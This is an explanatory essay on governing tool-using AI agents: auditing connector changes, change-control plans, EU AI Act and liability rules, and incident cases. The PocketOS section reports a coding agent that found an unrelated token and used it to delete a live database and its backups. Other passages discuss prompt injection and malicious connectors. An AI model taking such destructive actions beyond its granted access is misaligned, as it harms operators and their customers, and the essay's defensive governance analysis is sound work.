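Sharkey and colleagues would leave less to the operator's judgement. They recommend an audit for changes to a system's affordances, including risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. These changes include those to plugins, guardrails, the software around the model and the number of people who can use the system. They also call for a new audit when the standing instructions change enough to affect what the system can do, or when someone changes a database that the model draws on.

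The rule is hard to evade. An operator who decides case by case will be tempted to call every new connector a minor change, and a long series of minor changes can turn B into C. But Sharkey and colleagues were writing about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and they want audits to be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances. On that principle, adding a currency to an exchange-rate tool needs far less scrutiny than adding a shell.

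A full evaluation after every change would be very expensive. Suppose the firm allows all ten connectors and each one changes twice a month. Repeating the 3,900 runs for the twelve configurations and the full toolset would take 78,000 runs a month. The firm could skip the configurations in which the changed connector is off. Each connector is on in six of the twelve configurations and in the full toolset, so each change would still require 2,100 runs, or 42,000 a month. If the toolset changes daily, the next change may arrive before the tests of the last one are finished.

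Sharkey and colleagues discuss a similar problem with databases that a system builds while it runs. These need constant auditing, whereas an auditor can check a fixed database once. Pinning a tool keeps it fixed, so it doesn't need constant auditing either. The firm could collect a month's updates, test them together in 3,900 runs and release them on one day. Security repairs would have to wait too, so urgent ones need a faster route with a shorter test.

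### Agreeing on permitted changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a medical device manufacturer to get a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety. Under a December 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without seeking another authorisation. FDA slides describe these plans as optional.

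FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies this to devices that contain AI, and the FDA issued a new version in August 2025. The 2024 text divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the tests for each change and the results it must achieve.
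- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause for the failure that is unrelated to the plan. Significant changes outside the plan and changes to the plan itself usually need a new application.

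The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This would matter for C. Suppose the firm accepts any update that raises the failure rate by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. Ten updates could then raise the rate from 1% to 6%, even though each one passed its comparison with the version before it.

The accounting firm has less control than a device manufacturer, which decides when its own product changes. A supplier can update a remote connector without asking the firm, so a plan for C can include only changes that the application can block until the tests are done. No regulator reviews the firm's plan, so someone other than the person who wants the new connectors should approve it.

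C's plan might permit the following changes:

- A supplier may reword a description if the tool's inputs stay the same, a person has read the new text and 60 campaigns are clean.
- The firm may install a new version of a connector on its own machines if a code review finds no new network addresses and 60 campaigns are clean.
- The firm may remove a tool after 60 clean campaigns. The tests are needed because removing a legitimate tool can make a malicious one more successful, as Zhang and colleagues found.

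The plan should also require a full evaluation after a set number of such changes, perhaps five, because effects too small for a short test to detect can add up.

### One month of changes to C

Suppose connector 3 looks up exchange rates in a table on the firm's own machines, and connector 4 reads calendars through its supplier's server. The other seven optional connectors are locked. One month could look like this:

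| Day | Change | How the firm notices | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Connector 4's supplier rewords a description | The hash differs | The application blocks the tool; the firm approves the new text after 60 clean campaigns |
| 5 | Connector 4's server adds two tools | The list has new entries | Nothing, because the application withholds them |
| 9 | A new version of connector 3 contacts an outside address | Code review before installation | The firm suspends connector 3 and asks the supplier for an explanation |
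| 12 | An employee wants connector 8, which saves notes outside the firm | A request to the administrator | It stays locked, since it would need a new evaluation and gives C an outward channel |
| 16 | Connector 4 asks for permission to create appointments | A permission request | The firm refuses, because invitations can carry client data to outsiders |
| 20 | Version 8.3 of the office application loads tools on demand | The developer's release notes | A new evaluation before installation |
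| 24 | The model developer announces a successor to version M | The developer's notice | A new evaluation, combined with the one for version 8.3 |
| 29 | The application loads an instruction file from a folder of client uploads | The harness's log | The firm suspends C, reads the file and checks the conversations that used it |

These responses take 360 campaigns: 60 for the new description and 300 for the combined evaluation. A full evaluation after each of the eight changes would have taken 2,400. Evaluating the application and the model together saves 300 campaigns, but if the results get worse, the firm won't know which one is responsible.

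Suspending connector 3 also creates a configuration the firm has never tested. Under the plan, removing a tool requires another 60 campaigns, which brings the total to 420. The combined evaluation then has to use the toolset staff will have, without connector 3 if the supplier still hasn't explained the new address.

The schedule also depends on the model developer keeping version M available until the evaluation is finished. If the developer withdraws M earlier, the firm must either suspend C or let its staff use a model it hasn't tested with their tools.

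## Who is responsible for the assembled system

The accounting firm can refuse a connector or suspend C, but it can't make the model developer keep version M available or make a supplier show its code. To run C safely, the firm needs help from at least three other companies. European law requires some of them to help, but mainly when C does work the law classes as high-risk. For most of C's daily work, the firm has to rely on its contracts.

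### What each party can find out and change

| Party | Can find out | Can change | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves with the tools in its own tests | Training, filters on the model, who gets access | The firm's files, permissions and choice of connectors |
| Host developer | Which tools the model received and which calls it made | Approval steps, logging, the connectors on offer | Code on suppliers' machines; whether a particular payment is correct |
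| Tool supplier | Its own code and the calls that reach it | What the tool does, how narrow its credentials are, whether its actions are reversible | The other connectors and the rest of the conversation |
| Operator | The purpose, the data, the staff and the accounts | Which tools are on, and with which credentials | The model's training and most of the code |
| User | The task and what a correct result looks like | A single approval, or a connector if the operator allows it | Nearly everything else |

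The host developer's row is accurate only if the developer receives the logs. If the office application runs on the firm's own machines, perhaps only the firm has them. The gaps are smaller when one company holds several roles. For example, B's operator wrote the tools, so the model is the main part it can't inspect.

### The model and the agent under EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model is therefore two regulated objects with two sets of duties.

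A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. In C, the model developer is the provider of the model, the host developer is the provider of the system, and the accounting firm is the deployer. B's operator is probably both the provider and the deployer of its agent, because it built the agent around someone else's model and runs it. Connecting tools doesn't make either operator a provider of the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, an operator would become one only if it trained the model further with more than a third of the computing power originally used.

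The Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules for systems and for models both apply to them, but describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary". How the Act divides duties in a system like C is therefore partly a matter of interpretation.

The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products. Nannini and colleagues give August 2026 because they wrote before the EU postponed the dates.

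Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on its tools. In Nannini and colleagues' overview of nine kinds of agent, neither a customer-service agent that pays refunds nor an assistant that manages email is normally high-risk. B and C would therefore not be subject to the heaviest duties, while A, which has no tools, would be high-risk if an employer used it to rank job applicants. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs and loans, since a system needs only a chat window to make such decisions. But it also means the high-risk requirements on cybersecurity and human oversight don't cover the theft of a client's file through C.

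Some rules apply to every agent. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 B has had to let customers know that they are dealing with an AI. Nannini and colleagues would extend this duty to cover anyone who receives an agent's email. Its application to C is less certain, because the Act refers to systems that interact directly with people, and an employee who approves a message and sends it under their own name arguably comes between the system and the recipient.

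### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company that only bought a system can still end up with a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, gives three ways for this to happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
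- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But it has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A host developer can therefore avoid the whole obligation by adding one sentence to its terms, and it has a strong incentive to do so.

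### Ranking job applicants with C

Suppose the accounting firm receives 80 applications for a junior post. It lets C read the applicants' emails, writes standing instructions for ranking the applicants against the job description, and has C draft the rejections. Screening and ranking applicants is on the Annex III list, so the use is high-risk. Who has to meet the provider's duties depends on how C came to do this work.

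| Situation | Likely provider of the high-risk system | The firm's role |
|---|---|---|
| The host developer sells the application for recruitment | The host developer | Deployer |
| The host developer sells a general office assistant, and the firm sets up the ranking | The firm | Provider and deployer |
| The host developer sells the application for recruitment with listed connectors, and the firm adds one that searches applicants' social media | Probably the firm | Provider and deployer |

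As a deployer, the firm would have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. As a provider, it would also need a risk-management process, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy and cybersecurity, and a *conformity assessment* (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). For recruitment, the firm could carry out this check itself, but it would have to document a model and an application that it didn't build.

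In the second situation, the host developer's terms may exclude recruitment, and if so, it owes the firm no help. The model developer would still have to give documentation to companies that build on its model, but that documentation wouldn't cover the office application. For most small employers, the sensible choice is to buy a product whose maker accepts the provider's role, or to keep C out of recruitment.

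The firm's responsibility is less clear if one manager pastes five CVs into C and asks which looks best. The firm could argue that a single request doesn't change the system's intended purpose, and that the firm is still only a deployer. No court has decided the point. The argument would be hard to sustain if managers did this for every vacancy.

These high-risk duties don't bind the firm until December 2027, but other laws already do. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits decisions made solely by automated means, and employment law prohibits discrimination whatever software the employer uses.

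### When a new tool is a substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Adding the social-media connector in the table probably meets both conditions. The provider never assessed the connector, and it supplies information about applicants' private lives that could bias the ranking. Replacing one calendar connector with a similar one might meet only the first condition.

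According to Nannini and colleagues, selecting tools from a documented catalogue does not substantially modify an agent if the provider tested and assessed this behaviour in advance. Providers therefore have a reason to assess many connectors at the start, much as a device manufacturer lists planned changes for the FDA. Continued training on what the agent sees after release may be a substantial modification.

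The hardest case is an agent that gradually goes beyond its documented uses by combining tools in new ways or accumulating memories. No one decides to make that change, and it doesn't happen on a specific date. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent if they can't trace such drift. They recommend saving versions of the tool catalogue, the memory and the rules at set intervals, so that a provider can at least tell what changed.

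Remote connectors can also change without any action by the firm or the host developer. Suppose the supplier of a calendar connector changes its code overnight, and the recruitment system starts receiving applicants' private appointments. Article 25 puts the provider's duties on whoever makes the modification, which here might be the supplier, but the supplier may not know that any recruitment system uses its calendar. By contrast, a reworded tool description might have no legal effect but still call for new safety tests.

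### What tool suppliers owe

The AI Act gives tool suppliers no role of their own and affects them mainly through contracts. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

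If the firm became the provider of a recruitment system with three connectors, it would need agreements with the connectors' suppliers. Useful terms would include notice before any change to a tool's description or code, a list of the outside addresses the tool contacts, and a test account. A small accounting firm is unlikely to get all this from a large software company, which normally offers everyone the same terms.

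The duty doesn't cover suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. This exception protects volunteers, who couldn't reasonably negotiate with every company that downloads their code, but it also removes the duty for many of the free MCP servers that anyone can publish. The exception could apply to a package like postmark-mcp, the mail server that began copying every message, if it were released under such a licence. The operator would then have to check the code or avoid the tool.

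A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, imposes duties directly on suppliers. It covers network-connected software that companies sell, whether or not its use is high-risk. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and the full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside the law. They also found that the planned standards address conventional weaknesses, such as poor access control, but not prompt injection.

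### What model developers have to do about tools

The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses *systemic risk*. Providers of such models have additional duties to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Most can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

The code's chapter on safety and security lists sources of systemic risk that a provider should consider, including the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. Under the chapter, the provider should also test the model with software and tools like those it is expected to be used with. Testing the model without tools is therefore not enough if the provider expects customers to run it as an agent.

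This is useful to the accounting firm because it should produce test results from configurations closer to C. But like Anthropic's risk reports, the code covers large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, not the theft of a client's file.

### Starting from what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should first take a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They put this ahead of classifying the agent's architecture, because most agents have similar architectures and the applicable laws depend on the agent's effects.

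The inventory from C's security review already covers most of this, but it leaves out the people affected and the purpose, which often determine what law applies.

| Action | People affected | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|
| B looks up an order and pays a refund | The customer | Disclosure that it is an AI; data protection |
| C reads an employee's mailbox | The employee and everyone who wrote to them | Data protection; confidentiality of communications |
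| C sends mail to a client | The client and anyone mentioned in the message | Data protection; possibly disclosure that it is an AI |
| C ranks applicants | The applicants | High-risk duties; data protection, including limits on automated decisions |
| C assesses whether a person can repay a loan | That person | High-risk duties; data protection |

The last two rows may not require a new tool. With the same mailbox and files, an employee could have C summarise a client's accounts and then assess the client's ability to repay a loan. An inventory based only on the tool list would miss this change in use, so the firm also has to ask its staff what they use C for.

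This advice is a legal analysis by independent experts, not official guidance, and parts of it rest on draft standards. It is still a sound place to start because the same list supports both the legal review and the security tests.

### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes *strict liability*, which means that a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers of defective components can be liable too, and so can a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

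That last rule would suit a system with five contributors, but the directive covers few of the losses that C or B could cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data in professional use. An accounting firm can't claim for lost business, and a client can't claim merely because a stranger has read their tax return. Nannini and colleagues illustrate the directive with a financial adviser agent whose outdated data causes a client to sell at a loss. This example seems wrong, because the directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

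For a stolen client file, data protection law matters more. Spain's data protection authority said in its February 2026 guidance on agents that the organisation that deploys an agent and decides why it processes personal data remains legally responsible, even when the agent acts autonomously. The Dutch authority took the same position that month. The Spanish guidance also adopts a version of the Rule of Two, which Meta proposed as engineering advice, so a regulator could now ask the accounting firm why it ignored the rule.

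The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks. A firm whose client data leaked would have to rely on its contracts or sue for *negligence*, which means showing that another party failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. With five parties involved, each defendant can point to a safeguard that someone else left out. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the contracts matter even more.

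Those contracts tend to favour the companies that write them. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, third-party services are subject to their own terms and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for them. Anthropic's consumer terms have contained a similar disclaimer. Anthropic's 2025 policy for its connector directory requires suppliers to describe their tools accurately, but they owe that duty to Anthropic, so the accounting firm probably couldn't enforce it. Business customers have separate terms, which large customers may be able to negotiate.

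Insurance may not fill the gap. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are adding broad exclusions for AI, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an email that C sent without approval.

### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's access in advance, make named people accountable for the agent, add technical controls and help users use it responsibly. The framework is not binding, but an operator without a legal department can reasonably follow these steps in order.

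In the United States, NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its request for information covers hidden instructions, poisoned data, governance controls and agent identity (how a system can tell which agent is acting and for whom). Agent identity matters when deciding who is responsible for an incident. If C sends mail with an employee's ordinary login, the mail server's records look the same whether the employee or the model wrote the message. A separate login for the agent would show which of them to investigate.

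### Arguments over the main burden

Under the laws described so far, the victim of an ordinary accident bears much of its cost. One principle from the economics of law for deciding who should bear it is to place liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For a deployment like C, there is a case for each of four parties.

The operator is usually considered responsible for the assembled system. The accounting firm chose the purpose, connected the data, switched on the tools and earns money from the result. It is also best placed to find out exactly which tools run together. European data protection authorities already hold operators responsible for personal data. But holding the operator responsible does little good if it can't get the facts it needs. In a 2025 index of 30 agent products, fewer than 20% of developers disclosed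 formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations.

An operator may also shift responsibility to its staff. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. An employee who approves 60 of C's emails a day is in that position. Most developers in Anthropic's approval study let a dangerous command through, so blaming the employee for missing a harmful email would be unfair and would prevent very few failures.

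For many failures, the **host developer** is a better candidate. Its software runs most tool calls, so it can stop a call before it runs, and one improvement protects all of its customers. Most of the software that can enforce limits from outside the model is also the host developer's. Nannini and colleagues argue that such software must enforce these limits, and that a system prompt telling a model not to delete files is not a security control.

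The host developer doesn't know enough about the job. It can recognise that C is about to send a tax return, but not whether the recipient is the client's new adviser or a thief. If it were liable for every mistake, it would probably ask for approval so often that employees stopped reading the requests, or use its terms to exclude whole areas of work. Nannini and colleagues describe this choice for general-purpose platforms, which can restrict the permitted uses or build for the most demanding use they can foresee. Most will prefer to restrict uses because it is cheaper.

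Only the **model developer** can reduce the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions or take steps nobody asked for. It also has the most money and expertise, and a better model helps in every deployment. Progress on prompt injection since 2025 has come largely from model developers, so it would be odd to give them no responsibility for the problem.

Yet the model developer can't see C's credentials or data, and no training can eliminate a model's errors. Full liability would give the developer a strong reason to allow only connectors it had approved or built. That might well be safer, but it would also let a few model developers decide which software companies could sell tools for agents. The developer of a model with public weights has no control over the tools.

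The **tool supplier** knows its own code and can often make mistakes harmless. A delay before permanent deletion or a credential that works for only one task protects against mistakes by people, programs and models. The supplier can add these measures without knowing anything about AI.

However, they don't protect against harmful combinations, which a supplier can't see. Also, many suppliers are volunteers who would withdraw their tools if they faced large claims. A criminal supplier would ignore the liability and be hard to find.

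### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident in April 2026 involved most of these parties. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, used the coding application Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its data with the cloud company Railway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live customer database, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so a single request deleted both.

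The agent had no approved tool for this. It found a *token*, a stored credential, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a request from the command line. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's account partly supports the complaint about its design. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that a deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one made through its programming interface took effect immediately.

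| Party | What could have prevented the loss | What it could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | A model that asks before deleting anything | How often the model acts without asking in tests |
| Cursor (host developer) | A block or approval step for the command | The text of the command, just before running it |
| Railway (infrastructure supplier) | A delay before deletion, narrower tokens, separate backups | What the token allowed, and that the deletion was permanent |
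| PocketOS (operator and user) | No token within the agent's reach; a recent backup elsewhere | That the agent could read its files, but by Crane's account not what the token allowed |

Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online disagreed. They have a strong case on backups, because the most recent full copy that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. A company can keep a separate daily backup without knowing anything about AI or tokens.

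Tom's Hardware also quotes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed and had violated every principle it was given. The confession is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and the explanation may not match the actual cause. The confession does suggest that the instructions against guessing were in the context and didn't work.

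Any one of the four could have prevented the loss, so the question of who caused it has no single answer. Railway could probably have prevented it most easily, because its dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. It extended the delay to the programming interface within days, which now protects every customer from the same mistake. The change had a drawback, because automated programs had relied on immediate deletion. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the company was reviewing its token permissions.

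An inventory of everything the command line could reach, including that token, would have helped PocketOS. The revised Product Liability Directive would not have helped, even if it had applied, because PocketOS is a company and the data was for professional use. The AI Act's agreements with suppliers would not have helped either, because a coding agent for car rental software is not normally high-risk.

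### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a larger case, but less useful for deciding how to divide responsibility. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallet team. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job interview with a programming assignment that contained malicious code.

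The attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools only after that, on 20 October, to help them reach two more engineers' computers, according to Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal points out that the other steps, including the misuse of an overly broad permission to deploy software, didn't require a model. Landymore's headline blames employees' use of AI to write code, which overstates the role of the June incident. The immediate cause of that incident was a malicious advertisement, which the employee could have clicked while looking for any other program.

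This attack also differs from prompt injection. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so the AI tool may have received their requests as coming from an authorised user. A model that ignored every hidden instruction in emails and web pages could still have followed the attackers' requests. To judge the model developer's or host developer's share of the responsibility, an investigator would need to know which model ran the tool, what permissions it had and whether anything in the requests should have raised suspicion.

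The case against the operator is clearer. Binance ran the tool, employed the engineers and set the permissions. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that in late November the company's co-CEO said it would tighten employees' access to sensitive information after loosening some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. This doesn't establish that the loosened permissions made the theft possible, but only Binance could have decided what access each of its employees and AI tools needed.

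### Dividing the burden for C

Together, the two cases support making the operator answerable to the people whose data it holds, and the other parties answerable to the operator for what only they can know or change. A client of the accounting firm should not have to work out whether the model, the application or a connector lost a tax return. The firm should compensate the client and then recover the money from a supplier that hid a change, a host developer whose approval step failed, or a model developer that misreported its tests.

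The firm can write part of this into its contracts, alongside the assumptions and guarantees in its safety case. It could ask the model developer for results from tests with mail and file tools, the host developer for a log of every tool definition the model received, and each supplier for notice of changes. Some will refuse. If the supplier of connector 4 excludes all liability in its terms, the firm alone would bear any loss caused by a changed tool. Before an employee asks for the calendar, the firm should decide whether it is worth having on those terms.
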